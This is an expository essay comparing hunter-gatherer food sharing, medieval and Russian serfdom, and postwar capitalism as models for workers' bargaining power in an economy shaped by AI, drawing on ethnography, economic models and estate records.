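# Hunter-Gatherer Sharing, Serfdom and Postwar Capitalism as Comparisons for an AI Economy

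## The three regimes and the meaning of bargaining power

Economists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers who ask what AI will do to workers often compare an AI economy with older ones. Three comparisons are common. In hunter-gatherer bands, people shared food and owned little. Under serfdom, peasants owed work to a lord and could not leave without his consent. In the industrial capitalism of the decades after 1945, large firms employed much of a broad middle class. Each is a labour regime, a set of rules and customs that determine who works, for whom, on what terms, and who gets the product.

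A six-panel figure in an appendix to *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (McGurk and Khachaturov, 2026) shows all three regimes alongside the present economy and a guess at the next one. Its caption names what organises scarcity, status and dependence in each regime. Most of the paper is about how to certify that a person did a piece of work.

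| Panel | What organises scarcity, status and dependence |
|---|---|
| Hunter-gatherer bands | Reciprocity among kin; skill in finding food |
| Medieval hierarchy | Land, rank and obligation |
| Russian serfdom | Ties to an estate, limits on movement, forced farm work |
| Industrial and postwar capitalism | A broad middle, resting on scarce human work and membership of organisations |
| Post-industrial capitalism | An hourglass of capital owners, people with credentials, and service workers |
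| Hypothesised AI economy | Income from owning AI infrastructure; a premium for human presence; a squeezed middle; cheap machine-made goods for the mass of buyers |

McGurk and Khachaturov call the panels "conceptual schematics rather than quantitative distributions". The panels aren't based on measured incomes, and the caption gives no dates or historical sources. The last panel is a prediction of an economy with two peaks and a thin middle, where the tallest peak belongs to the owners of AI infrastructure (the data centres, chips, energy, models and distribution channels needed to supply AI at scale). The figure is a good list of things to look for, but it isn't evidence that any of these economies worked as drawn.

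An earlier paper, *The Social Impact of Generative LLM-Based AI* (2024), compares a similar series of economies, sorted by their main technology, but explains wealth and status among hunter-gatherers by how much food each person brings in, which depends on strength, eyesight and general health. McGurk and Khachaturov put kinship and reciprocity (giving in the expectation of receiving from the same person or group later) beside skill. The two accounts suggest opposite lessons for AI, since the first implies that people who produce little have been poor in every regime, and the second that kin have kept some of them from poverty. The field evidence mostly supports McGurk and Khachaturov on food, since in the best-documented camps a hunter's large game is shared with the whole camp, and partly supports the older paper on status, since good hunters do earn respect.

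### Who, where and when

Most of what we know about how foraging bands share and make decisions comes from anthropologists who lived with them in the twentieth century. *Fiercely Egalitarian* (Thomson, Lew-Levy and colleagues, 2025) draws on 666 paragraphs of such accounts on four African peoples: the Hadza of northern Tanzania, the Mbuti of the Ituri rainforest in the Democratic Republic of Congo, the San of Botswana, Namibia and neighbouring countries, and the Okiek of Kenya and Tanzania. The fieldwork runs from 1917 to 2009, most of it between 1950 and 1985. Mbuti groups numbered 20 to 100 people. Hadza camps ranged from one to 100 people and traditionally moved every two to five weeks. Among the Hadza, Mbuti and San, nobody had exclusive ownership of wild food, anyone could leave one camp and join another, and respected elders could advise but had no power to give orders. The Okiek were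 more territorial, and their families inherited beehives and livestock.

These peoples are not a representative sample of hunter-gatherers. Thomson and colleagues first searched hunter-gatherer records worldwide and found more descriptions of hierarchy than of equality, though they suspect that their search terms skewed the result. They then focused on Africa because its foragers looked the most consistently egalitarian. Some foragers elsewhere were far from equal. *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence* cites archaeological signs of inequality, including slavery, on the Pacific Northwest coast. Even the egalitarian groups were less equal than the label suggests. Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden (2025), in *Egalitarianism is not Equality*, find inequality within them in seven domains, including leadership, gender and land, and propose that "egalitarian"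 should describe a society where most people can secure their own food, status and autonomy. On this evidence, the African camps are a real and well-described regime, but it is unsafe to treat them as the original condition of mankind.

Serfdom is a legal order in which peasants owe a lord work or payments and may not leave without his consent. It took shape in western Europe during the early Middle Ages and had mostly disappeared from England by about 1500. But east of the Elbe, landowners in Poland, Prussia and Bohemia tightened their hold on peasants from the sixteenth century, and the Russian law code of 1649 removed the time limit on a lord's right to recover a runaway. Joseph II ended personal bondage in Bohemia in 1781, though labour dues lasted there until 1848, and Alexander II freed Russia's privately owned serfs in 1861. In *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky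 (2011) describe feudal labour, in which they include dues and special taxes paid to landowners as well as forced work, as the most important employment relationship in Europe outside the cities until the nineteenth century. This is truer of the continent than of England, where many farm labourers already worked for wages in 1700. Serfdom ended so much later in Russia than in England that McGurk and Khachaturov have good reason to draw two panels.

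The postwar regime covers the United States, western Europe and Japan. Historians usually date it from 1945 to the oil shock of 1973, a period when output and ordinary wages rose quickly together and many people spent decades with one employer. McGurk and Khachaturov trace its middle class to the growth of "cognitive occupations", jobs that firms could fill only with human time and judgment. That describes accountants and engineers well but car workers less well, since they reached middle-class incomes through factory jobs and, very often, union contracts. The caption of their figure fits car workers better than their main text does, because it mentions "organizational membership".

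### A formula for the worker's share

Bargaining power is the ability to get a larger share of what two sides produce together, because the other side would lose by a refusal. Economists have a compact way of writing down what it depends on:

w = b + β(y − b)

Here w is the worker's income, y is the value of the work, and b is the outside option, which is what the person could live on if they refused or left the present arrangement. The difference y − b is the surplus, which is what the work produces beyond the outside option and therefore what the two sides have to bargain over. The worker gets a fraction β (beta) of the surplus.

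If a weaver's work is worth 100 a year to a workshop owner, the weaver would have 40 to live on without the job, and the two split the gain evenly, then y = 100, b = 40 and β = 0.5. The surplus is 60, so the weaver gets 40 plus half of 60, which is 70, and the owner keeps 30.

If a second workshop opens nearby and the weaver's outside option rises to 60, the surplus shrinks to 40 and her income becomes 60 + 20 = 80. Her output and her half share of the surplus are unchanged, but she earns 10 more because she would lose less by refusing the owner's offer. If instead b stays at 40 and β falls to 0.2, perhaps because the owner has learned that she hates to haggle, her income drops to 40 + 12 = 52. With b fixed, her income rises by only β times any increase in the value of her work, so at β = 0 it would be 40 and would stay there even if a better loom doubled that value to 200.

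Economists often use "bargaining power" to mean only β. The wider sense is more useful for comparing regimes, because the weaver gained power over her own terms when the second workshop opened, even though her β did not change.

*Wages and the Value of Nonemployment* (Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues, 2020) reviews studies of how wages change when a particular firm becomes more productive or more profitable, and arrives at an average β of about 0.1. With that figure, the weaver in the first example would earn 46. The formula can also be written w = βy + (1 − β)b, so when β is 0.1, nine tenths of the weight falls on the outside option, and wages should follow it closely.

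Jäger and colleagues tested this in Austria, where reforms in 1976, 1985, 1989 and 2001 raised unemployment benefits for some workers but not others, depending on their earlier pay. They compared wage growth in the two groups. The formula predicts that an extra dollar of benefit should add 48 cents to the wage. The figure is below 90 cents because someone who leaves a job expects to live on benefits only until they find another. Allowing for people who never claim, and for benefits that run out, lowers the prediction to 24 cents. The measured effect was less than one cent, and the data rule out anything above three cents.

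This result seriously weakens the case for using the formula to forecast wages. One possible explanation is that employed people bargain with a rival job offer in mind and hardly think about benefits, but then the wages of people hired straight out of unemployment should have moved, and they moved far less than the theory requires. Another is that each side in a wage negotiation threatens delay and neither seriously considers walking away. Outside options are still central to the theory. *Labor Market Monopsony* (Kline 2025), a review of research on employers with the power to set wages, describes the core of that theory as a mapping from workers' outside options to wages. The Austrian reforms also changed b only modestly, for people who could expect to work again soon. Their position was very different from that of serfs who risked capture if they left, or San foragers who could gather food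 wherever they went. For differences that large, the formula is still useful for sorting out causes, as long as its numbers aren't treated as estimates.

### Four questions to ask of any regime

**Is the person's work needed?** This is the question behind y. The simple formula assumes that the owner gets nothing if the weaver refuses. An owner who can replace the weaver by morning loses much less, so this weaver has a smaller surplus to bargain over, even if the cloth is excellent. Most people's income today depends on the answer. According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), consumers have money to spend mainly because they can do useful work, and if AI labour replaces human labour, money will by default stop flowing mainly to workers.

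**Can they leave and still live?** This is b, and its opposite is dependence, which means needing a particular person, estate, firm or system to live. *Power-Dependence Relations*, by the sociologist Richard Emerson (1962), gave the idea its standard form. A depends on B more when A wants what B controls more, and less when A can get it elsewhere more easily. B's power over A equals A's dependence on B. On this account, power belongs to a relationship, so calling someone powerful makes sense only if we say over whom.

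Emerson gives the example of two children who have only each other to play with and who take turns. Then a third child moves into the neighbourhood and befriends only one of them. The one with the new friend can now play with someone else, and Emerson predicts that he will slowly come to dominate the other, who has done nothing differently. An employee loses power in the same way when their employer finds a second source of labour.

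Where land is open, a family's outside option is what it can gather or grow there. Once someone can keep the family off the land, its outside option is whatever that owner or another one will allow. The owner can then charge rent, in the economist's sense of income from controlling something scarce that others need, beyond what it costs to supply. Land is the classic source of rent, but a water hole or a supply of advanced chips could also be one. Workers can earn rent too, when their skill is scarce. McGurk and Khachaturov build their argument on this idea, claiming that AI can leave a job in place but remove the scarcity rent attached to it.

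**Who can use force, or act together?** In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, an employer first invests in coercion, written g, and a worker who refuses the contract gets her outside option minus g. They call g "guns", but it also includes guards, confiscated identity papers and a court that favours employers. The threat can work even if nobody carries it out, as long as the employer has paid for the means. Because employers can use force, workers can be worse off when their labour is needed. The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that serfdom and slavery are more likely where labour is scarce, because free workers would cost the most there.

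Weaker parties can gain bargaining power by acting together. Emerson describes how they can merge into a single actor, so that the stronger party can no longer play them off against each other, and gives organised labour as a historical example. In the weaver's case, an owner who faces all the weavers at once could lose the whole workshop's output and may have to concede a larger β. Thomson and colleagues found that Hadza, Mbuti and San foragers similarly formed coalitions to stop anyone who tried to dominate the rest, usually by ridicule and, in stubborn cases, by shunning.

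### What status adds

Status is a person's standing in other people's eyes and any claims that come with it. The formula does not include it, but Emerson thought it grew out of the same bargaining. He argued that groups give prestige to the members who could most easily leave, because giving it takes little from the group and the recipients value it highly. He suspected that physicists rank above plumbers largely because they are harder to replace. If he was right about all status, a machine that made people easy to replace would lower their standing along with their pay.

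But some status has little to do with being hard to replace, and it can still bring income or protection. A medieval lord collected dues by virtue of rank and land, and no peasant could win the position by being better at it. In many countries the law requires a licensed person to answer for certain medical or legal decisions. McGurk and Khachaturov see this as a floor under those professions, held in place by regulation rather than the market. Birth could also take claims away. A Russian serf might be the best ploughman in the district and still have no right to offer his work to a better master. Among the Hadza, only initiated men divide the most sacred and nutritious cuts of large game, and everyone normally gets some of the meat.

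## Food sharing among hunter-gatherers, and where ownership replaced it

A Hadza camp feeds everyone in it without an employer, a market or a chief. Part of the explanation is that meat arrives irregularly. In the 1980s the anthropologist Kristen Hawkes and her colleagues found that Hadza men who hunted large animals killed one on only about three days in a hundred. Suppose each hunter has a 3% chance of a kill on any day, independently of the others. A family that ate only its own hunter's kills would then get large game in about 19% of weeks (1 − 0.97⁷). In a camp with eight hunters, who hunt for a combined 56 days a week, at least one would make a kill in about 82% of weeks (1 − 0.97⁵⁶). Sharing adds no meat, but it lets every family eat large game in most weeks. The successful hunter's family also gives up less than it seems to, because an animal weighing several hundred kilos will rot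 before one household can finish it.

### How a camp gets a hunter to share

Sharing benefits the camp as a whole, but the hunter has to give away most of his kill, and he does so largely because people ask. Under this custom, called demand sharing, anyone who asks for food or goods gets some, and no one records a debt. According to the entry on hunting and gathering in the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology, the person in need starts the transfer, and the owner has to justify keeping anything. People often gesture at the food or simply take some without speaking.

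Children learn the manners of sharing early. In the introduction to *Towards a Broader View of Hunter-Gatherer Sharing*, Lavi and Friesem (2019) describe a film in which an Aboriginal Australian two-year-old asks his aunt for the fish she is grilling. She tells him to "say you do not have a fish". He rephrases and gets a piece at once. Lavi takes this as a lesson in how to claim a share while leaving the other person free to respond.

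A good hunter could still try to turn meat into influence, and bands have ways of stopping him. The !Kung, a San people of the Kalahari, customarily insult a hunter's meat. The anthropologist Richard Lee learned this in the 1960s, when he bought the fattest ox he could find for a Christmas feast and the whole camp told him for days that it was a bag of bones. One of the men later explained that a young man who kills a lot of game starts to think of himself as a chief, so they belittle whatever he brings home. Hadza men get a similar result by gambling with arrows as stakes. Each man ends up carrying arrows that others made, and an arrow's maker has a claim on the animal it kills, so the best hunters keep losing meat to other men.

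The anthropologist Christopher Boehm called this pattern a "reverse dominance hierarchy", in which the many dominate the few who would otherwise dominate them. It doesn't require foragers to be unusually kind. *Hunter-Gatherer ‘Egalitarianism’ Is More Complicated Than We Thought*, a 2026 Baylor University release about Stibbard-Hawkes's work, attributes equality to social pressure, negotiation and demands that limit what anyone can pile up.

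If ridicule fails to restrain an overbearing man, people can leave for another camp, and he soon has fewer people to dominate. Foragers often move to visit friends, or because they miss a place, so leaving needn't look like a rebellion. They lose little by leaving, because the next camp also shares with whoever is there.

### Why storage matters to power

James Woodburn, who began living with the Hadza in the late 1950s, classified societies by the time between work and reward. In an immediate-return society, people eat what they get within a few days, and their tools are simple enough for anyone to replace. In a delayed-return society, people do work that yields food later, such as building boats, weirs or beehives, or they dry and store food. The Hadza, the Mbuti and many San groups have immediate-return societies, while the Okiek, who inherit hives, and all farmers have delayed-return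 ones.

People who must wait for the return on their work need to protect their claim to it. A man who spends two weeks building a fish weir needs others to accept that the fish in it are his, and he may need relatives to help him insist on it. The encyclopedia entry traces property, organised kin groups and leaders to this delay between investment and return. Once his neighbours accept his claim, he can refuse to share the fish with them.

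A Hadza hunter can't make such a refusal. His neighbours like his meat, but they will eat some of it whether or not they please him, so in Emerson's terms they don't depend on him in particular. He can't pay for labour with meat that people would get anyway, or threaten to withhold it. If he tries to give orders, they can join another camp and have the same claim on someone else's kill. In the formula w = b + β(y − b), the outside option b is then almost as large as y, the value of staying, so there is hardly any surplus to bargain over, whatever the value of β. Hunting skill earns him respect and perhaps a better marriage, but it doesn't give him control over other people's labour.

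The same custom makes it hard to get ahead by saving. When some !Kung families began keeping goats, Lee saw relatives arrive expecting to eat the animals, and a herder who refused looked stingy. Households that kept their animals alive through a dry year did it by refusing hungry relatives. Demand sharing protects people from having a master partly by stopping everyone, themselves included, from building up a herd.

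### Is "reciprocity" the right word?

McGurk and Khachaturov describe reciprocity among kin as the organising principle of forager life. Anthropologists have debated this for decades, because several different motives could explain the same food sharing.

| Explanation | Who controls where the food goes | Who should receive most |
|---|---|---|
| Kin preference | The giver | Close relatives, whether or not they give back |
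| Reciprocity | The giver | People who have given before |
| Demand sharing | The person who asks | Whoever is present and asks |
| Tolerated taking | The taker | Whoever needs the food more than the holder cares to defend it |

The biologist W. D. Hamilton explained kin preference with a formula. Natural selection favours helping a relative when the giver's loss is less than the receiver's gain multiplied by their relatedness, which is 0.5 for full siblings and 0.125 for cousins. Giving up 100 calories is therefore worthwhile if a full sister gains the equivalent of more than 200, or a cousin more than 800. Tolerated taking depends instead on how much the food is worth to each person. A man with 80 kilos of meat gets very little from the eightieth kilo, while a hungry neighbour would get a lot from it. The neighbour will therefore fight harder for it, and the owner does better to let it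 go.

The clearest test comes from the Agta of the Philippines, who fish, gather and hunt, and trade some of what they get to neighbouring farmers for rice. Smith, Dyble and colleagues (2016), in *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation*, asked households in six camps at the end of each day whom they had given food to and received it from, and gathered 103 days of answers. In three camps, households gave mainly to those that gave to them. The researchers found no reliable sign of this in the other three. They also scored each camp's stability from 0, for a complete change of residents between visits, to 1, for no change. The reciprocal camps averaged 0.57 and the others 0.28. But six camps are too few to show whether stability explains the difference, especially as the reciprocal camps were also twice as large, at about 17 families against 8, and one of them was less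 stable than one of the non-reciprocal camps.

The team had 290 adults in 18 camps play two games with photographs of themselves and up to ten camp-mates. In the giving game, players received tokens, each worth 125 grams of rice, and put each one on their own picture or someone else's. In the taking game, the camp-mates' pictures started with one or two tokens each, and players could take as many as they liked. Players in the giving game kept 63% of the rice on average, with camp averages from 27% to 100%. Eleven camps had a stability score, which ran from 0 for a camp that changed completely to 1 for a camp where nobody ever moved. The model fitted to these camps implies that people in a camp scoring 1 would give away 68 percentage points more than people in a camp scoring 0, and would take 66 points less. The real scores lay between 0.12 and 0.79, so the actual differences were smaller.

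When players gave rice, the odds that they gave to a particular person were about 50% higher if that person had given to them, and nearly four times as high for a parent, child or sibling as for an unrelated person. When players took rice, kinship and past favours made no difference. They took a little more from people who lived close by, and the odds of losing rice were about eleven times as high for people with two tokens as for people with one.

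I find the contrast between the games more convincing than the result on stability.

The stable camps tended to be near towns, where the Agta have churches, schools, clinics and paid work, so stability may partly be a proxy for something else about settled life. The Ache of Paraguay offer some independent support. As nomads in the forest, they shared meat with the whole camp, but after they settled on reservations they shared it mostly with regular partners.

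Crittenden and Zes (2015), in *Food Sharing among Hadza Hunter-Gatherer Children*, studied how children share food when no adults are in charge. They watched 35 children aged 2 to 17 in two bush camps over 36 days in 2005 and 2006. The children's families were among the roughly 250 of about 1,000 Hadza who lived almost entirely by hunting and gathering, and the children collected much of their own food, including fruit, birds and tubers. The researchers recorded 62 midday meals, eaten while the adults were away, and worked out how many calories each child gave to whom. Children and adults agreed that the children could share this food as they pleased.

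Of the 106 pairs who shared, 54 were kin and 52 were not. Closer relatives shared more, with a correlation of 0.14 between relatedness and the amount given. The correlation between what one child gave another and what that child gave back was higher, at 0.24. Crittenden and Zes conclude that reciprocity characterises most of the sharing pairs, which is a strong conclusion given that a correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation. The kin effect may come from siblings living together. The firmest result is that older children gave much more than younger ones (a correlation of 0.64), which suggests that Hadza children share more as they grow up.

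People in Fransfontein, a community of about 150 households in north-western Namibia, no longer forage for a living, but they still share food. They live on livestock, farm wages, money from relatives in the cities and state pensions. Most of the food they share is milk from their cows, or sugar and tea from a shop. In *Reciprocity on Demand*, Schnegg (2015) reports that people there usually answered "To everyone" when he asked to whom one must give food. A child sent next door for sugar doesn't say please or thank you. Visible groceries invite requests, so shopkeepers wrap even a packet of tea in dark plastic, and teachers with steady salaries shop in towns up to 150 kilometres away.

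In 2004 Schnegg's team visited 62 households every morning for ten days and asked about the previous day's transfers. They counted 1,087 gifts of food and small goods, 508 of them between households in the sample. Half of those 508 gifts passed along just 30 relationships. If people had given to whoever asked, and everyone had been equally likely to ask, the gifts would have been spread thinly over many pairs. Of the pairs that exchanged anything, 44% (55 pairs) gave in both directions. In 10,000 simulated networks where each household had as many giving and receiving ties as in real life, the average was about 7 two-way pairs.

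A rule of giving to everyone can end in partnerships, as one household's experience shows. Olga, a woman in her sixties, handed her neighbour Sarah a good piece of goat over the fence when Sarah asked for it. A few days later Olga ran out of sugar and sent a child to Sarah's house. Sarah gave some, but the next day she refused, claiming to have none, though Olga could see her cooking for visitors. Olga stopped asking and decided to refuse Sarah's requests in future. She had kept no account of who owed what, but she still expected someone who took to give as well. Neighbours ask each other most because they can see what is in each other's pots, and pairs keep asking when both say yes.

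Schnegg chose his households to represent different ways of living, not at random, and he lacked the family trees to test for kin preference. A community with pensions and shops also cannot stand in for a foraging band. But the rule in Fransfontein was real, as the dark plastic bags show, and it still described the actual sharing of sugar poorly. That is a reason for caution about the ethnography of bands, since much of what anthropologists know about demand sharing comes from asking people what the rule is.

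"Reciprocity among kin" is therefore too narrow a label. Relatives receive more when the giver chooses, but large kills and mobile camps leave the giver little choice. The difference matters most to people who have little to offer, because someone who can never return a gift will eventually stop receiving food under strict reciprocity but will still eat under demand sharing, where anyone who is present and lacks food can claim some. Agta parents with more dependent children kept more rice and took more, which fits a system that responds to need. Even so, people can only claim food that they can see and reach, and only from those who can't easily keep them out.

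### The original affluent society

At a conference in 1966 the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins called hunter-gatherers "the original affluent society". He meant that they had enough because they wanted little and could get it without working long hours. His best evidence was Lee's diary of a !Kung camp at Dobe, in Botswana, over four weeks in 1964. Adults there spent about two and a half days a week, or roughly 15 hours, getting food.

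Lee later added making and mending tools, cooking, fetching water and other housework, which brought the week to 44.5 hours for men and 40.1 for women, before any childcare. That is still no more than a paid job plus housework in a rich country, but it isn't a life of leisure. Some other foragers spent longer getting food, such as Ache men, who spent close to seven hours a day on it. Short hours also didn't mean comfort, since about one in five !Kung babies died in their first year.

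Some of Sahlins's argument has survived the corrections. In 2019 Mark Dyble and colleagues reported that Agta adults who had moved into farming and other non-foraging work spent about 30 hours a week working away from camp, compared with about 20 for those who mainly foraged. The encyclopedia entry distinguishes affluence from abundance, noting that foragers mostly kept their production goals low and took care over distribution. Their free time also depended on free access to food. A !Kung woman could stop gathering at noon because the nuts would still be there the next day and no one could charge her for them.

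### Salmon, owners and slaves

Foragers on the north-west coast of North America, by contrast, had hereditary nobles, commoners and slaves. Salmon run up the same rivers there every year, through narrow places where a few families with weirs and traps can catch thousands, and dried salmon keeps through the winter.

The theory that best explains this starts from whether a food source is economically defensible, meaning that the gain from guarding it exceeds the effort. Haynie, Kavanagh and colleagues (2021), in *Pathways to social inequality*, explain that dense and predictable resources are easier to defend, because the area is small, everyone knows where it is, and the yield repays the effort. A salmon weir has these properties, unlike a herd of wandering eland. AI infrastructure may have them too.

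Smith and Codding (2021), in *Ecological variation and institutionalized inequality in hunter-gatherer societies*, tested the idea on 89 societies along the Pacific coast. They scored each for social ranking, unequal access to food and slavery, and allowed for similarities between neighbouring and related societies. Societies that relied on clumped and owned aquatic food, mostly salmon, were more unequal than those that lived on wild plants. Population pressure, group size and warfare had little or no connection with inequality. The test is slightly circular for access to food, since a society where some people own the fishery will tend to have unequal access by definition, but this problem doesn't affect the scores for rank or slavery.

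*Explaining Inequality in Northwest Coast and Native California Societies* (2026), by the same two authors, compares six explanations and finds robust support only for control of dense, predictable resources by part of a group. Storage alone explains less than Woodburn's scheme would suggest. Native Californians stored large amounts of acorns, yet many of their communities stayed fairly equal, probably because oaks spread over whole hillsides are harder for a few people to control than a fishing weir at one bend in a river.

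Ownership also varied with group size. Brian Codding and colleagues examined 157 foraging societies in western North America from around the time of European contact, and found that larger local groups were more likely to own resource sites and to fight over them. Dow and Reed (2023), in *The economics of early inequality*, point out that the link was strong for societies living on plants or aquatic food and absent for those focused on hunting. This is what we would expect if ownership depends on defensibility, because a group can guard a riverbank but not a herd.

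Besides fish, owners could gain labour, tribute or support in war. Smith, Mattison and DiNapoli (2022), in *Institutionalized Inequality in Small-Scale Societies*, describe a bargain between patrons and clients in which a kin group that controls the best sites lets others use them in return for these benefits. They note that in larger societies the same arrangement is called sharecropping, serfdom or hired labour.

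Salmon alone didn't produce nobles, however, since people had fished the region's rivers for thousands of years before hereditary rank appeared. Around the Salish Sea, between today's Seattle and Vancouver, small houses gave way to large plank-house villages with stored food, owned resources and inherited status between about 3,200 and 1,000 years ago, according to *Assessing population dynamics in the Central Salish Sea*. Smith and Codding (2023), in *Dimensions, Links, and Scales in the Behavioral Ecology of Inequality*, treat the long delay as an open question for archaeologists.

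David Graeber and David Wengrow offer a rival account in *Many seasons ago*. They compare the slave-owning nobles of the Northwest Coast with their neighbours in northern California, whose leaders prized hard work and self-restraint, and argue that the Californians rejected slavery on moral and political grounds. The Yurok, on the lower Klamath River, fit this argument. They had rich salmon runs, private fishing places, and both rich and poor families, but they kept few slaves. Ownership of the river seems to make a propertied class likely, but not to determine how much that class relies on slavery.

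### How closing the good sites creates a class without land

Dow and Reed describe how exclusion could turn equals into owners and labourers. In their model, a region has many food-producing sites of different quality, and people can move freely among them. Each extra worker at a site adds less food than the one before. When a site has few residents, they can't stop newcomers from walking in. Once it reaches a certain number, the residents can spot intruders and drive them off, and the threat is enough to keep outsiders away.

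In an invented example, n people at a good river site produce 120√n baskets of food a year, d is 9, and someone working the open land elsewhere can get 25 baskets. If anyone could enter, people would keep coming until a share at the river fell to 25 baskets, which happens at about 23 people. But once nine are there, they close the site. They produce 360 baskets and eat 40 each. They don't hire outsiders, because a tenth worker would add only about 20 baskets and would want 25.

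The population of the region grows. Other groups close other good sites, more people crowd onto the poor land that remains open, and a living there falls to 15 baskets. The nine owners can now hire people for 15. They hire seven, because an eighth would add less than 15 baskets. The sixteen people produce 480 baskets, the seven labourers receive 105 in total, and the owners keep almost 42 each. If the living on open land falls to 12, the owners hire sixteen people and keep about 45 each. The owners gain because the people outside have less to fall back on, not because the owners themselves have become stronger, cleverer or harder-working.

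In this model the labourers receive exactly their outside option, as if β were zero, so better technology can hurt them. It raises food output at first, but over generations the population also grows, groups close more sites, and the land left open gets worse. Dow and Reed conclude that commoners become poorer in absolute terms as the region becomes more productive. This result depends on their assumption that extra food eventually leads to more people, which held for most of history but hasn't held in rich countries for more than a century.

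Skeletons from the Channel Islands, off southern California, fit the sequence. Between about 2,200 and 1,000 years ago, signs of anaemia and infection became more common in the bones and men grew shorter. Many people's health may have been declining long before chiefdoms appeared, around 1,300 years ago. Dow and Reed think that better fishhooks and plank canoes fed a growing population, which then closed off the best sites. They acknowledge that none of their regional cases fully confirms the theory.

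In the model, population pressure leads people to close off the good sites, but it had almost no connection with inequality in Smith and Codding's 89 societies. Among the 408 societies that Haynie and colleagues compared, which include farmers and herders, hereditary classes were more common in societies with larger populations, intensive farming, and customs that leave land to a single heir. Both studies look at each society at only one point in time, so neither can show what came first. The model is more persuasive about what happens to outsiders once the good sites are closed than about why people began to close them.

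### Were early humans like the Hadza?

After the 1966 conference, many scholars treated camps like those of the Hadza as the starting point of human history, and salmon-fishing societies with nobles as a late exception. In *The Evolution of Equality*, Grant McCall and Karl Widerquist describe how researchers listed the traits living foragers have in common and attributed them to our earliest ancestors.

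The anthropologists Manvir Singh and Luke Glowacki argued in 2022 that this picture, which they call the nomadic-egalitarian model, is misleading. The foragers ethnographers met in the twentieth century mostly lived on land that farmers and states hadn't wanted. Earlier foragers also had rich coasts and river valleys, where some may have settled, gathered in large groups and formed social ranks. At Sunghir in Russia, about 34,000 years ago, mourners buried two children with thousands of ivory beads, which is hard to explain by anything the children had achieved.

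The opposing evidence is that such finds are scarce. Smith, Smith and Codding (2023), in *Toward an evolutionary ecology of (in)equality*, note that clear signs of inherited rank in graves and houses are rare until about 11,000 years ago, when the climate became steadier and good sites became more reliable and so more worth defending. They allow that earlier episodes of inherited rank may have come and gone. Rising seas have also drowned most of the coastline where Ice Age fishing villages would have stood, so the lack of evidence there counts for less than it would inland.

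A different challenge comes from psychology. *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence* describes an experiment in which 800 people, in groups of ten, judged whether there were more blue or yellow dots and then chose someone in the group to copy. They could see how often others had copied each person. Influence quickly became concentrated in a few people, with an average Gini coefficient of 0.47 (0 is perfect equality). An online experiment about dots is poor evidence about Ice Age camps, but it suggests that leaders can emerge without anyone controlling food. Followers can stop listening to such a leader whenever they like, so the leader's position is much weaker than that of someone who owns the weir.

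The longest dispute has been about the San. In *Land Filled with Flies* (1989), Edwin Wilmsen argued that they were never an isolated relic of the Stone Age. Herders and iron-users had lived in and around the Kalahari for well over a thousand years, and he argued that many San foraged because richer neighbours had pushed them to the bottom of a regional economy. Lee and Mathias Guenther disagreed with him over the evidence, including whether a word in an old traveller's record was "oxen" or "onions". They replied that the !Kung around Dobe had traded with outsiders but had run their own affairs until late in the nineteenth century.

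The evidence now points to large differences between San groups, and neither side's picture fits all of them. Demand sharing doesn't seem to depend on isolation, since the Agta have traded with farmers for about two thousand years and people in Fransfontein practise it with shop-bought sugar. So living foragers can show how a levelling custom works, even if they can't show how common it was 30,000 years ago. They also show that it can fail completely when someone else controls the means of living. In the Ngwato kingdom, in what is now Botswana, cattle-owning families held San as hereditary servants. The servants had no right to leave, and a master could pass them on to his heirs.

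## How serfdom took income from people who could not leave

The San servants of the Ngwato herded a master's cattle and lived on what he allowed them. A European serf was usually better off, because he had a house, and he fed his family from some land and a few animals. He paid for the land in work, money or produce. Much of the law of serfdom tried to stop peasants from leaving, because a lord who asked too much would otherwise lose them to another lord or to empty land.

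### What an English villein owed

In 1307 the monks of Battle Abbey, in Sussex, recorded what their tenants owed. One entry in Scargill-Bird's *Customals of Battle Abbey* (1887) is for John of Cayworth, a villein, or English serf, who had a house and thirty acres. He paid 24 pence a year in rent and at Christmas gave a cock and two hens, worth fourpence. He also harrowed the abbey's fields, carted its manure, mowed its meadow, brought in hay, beans and firewood, cut heath, and took grain to the abbey. These jobs add up to about 17 days a year at most.

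A clerk priced each job and subtracted the cost of the meals the abbey provided. Two days' mowing was worth 9 pence and the food cost 5, so the abbey gained 4. Two days' heath-cutting was worth 4 pence and the food again cost 5, so the clerk valued it at nothing. After meals, all John's work was worth 27½ pence a year, almost the same as his rent and poultry. At the clerk's rate of 2 pence for a day's heath-cutting, everything John owed in a year was worth about 28 days of ordinary labour.

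Other villeins owed far more. *Liber albus II*, a medieval estate survey on British History Online, lists tenants who held half a virgate, roughly 15 acres. They paid 18 pence in rent, but the surveyor valued their labour at 105 pence. Some villeins owed less. *Neifs and Villeins in Later Medieval England* (Coss, 2014) gives the example of John Heyn of Offchurch in Warwickshire, who paid a money rent, worked two days in autumn and came to the lord's court twice a year.

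The limits on a villein's family mattered as much as the dues. John could not marry off a daughter, or let a son become a cleric, without the abbey bailiff's approval. A daughter who married outside the manor took her future children with her, and a son in the Church was no longer available to plough. When John died, the abbey would take his best animal, and his heir would pay a year's rent to take over the farm.

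### Heavier burdens in Bohemia and Russia

In Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic, the burden was much heavier. Klein and Ogilvie (2017), in *Was Domar Right?*, used a 1757 tax register to work out the labour dues of 11,349 villages. In 84% of them, people owed their lord labour. The average village had 13 or 14 households and owed 27 days of work a week, or about two days per household, six times what John of Cayworth owed. Many households also had to bring oxen or horses. When Klein and Ogilvie convert the animals' work into human days, the weekly total per village rises from 27 to 321.

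Bohemian lords used this labour in ironworks, glassworks, breweries and fishponds as well as on farms. They controlled where serfs lived, whom they married and who could inherit or take over a holding. The villages that owed no labour still lived under these rules and paid their lords in money and goods. The state also forbade lords to compete for serfs by, for instance, asking for less work.

Russian landlords had the most power. According to *The Economic Effects of the Abolition of Serfdom* (Markevich and Zhuravskaya, 2017), they could set almost any level of quitrent (a payment in money or goods) or of unpaid work on their own fields, and change it when they liked. They could buy, sell and lease their serfs, though the law restricted selling people without land, and the state sometimes intervened in cases of starvation or torture. Until 1861, serfs had no right to marry without permission,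 own property, sign contracts, trade or speak for themselves in court.

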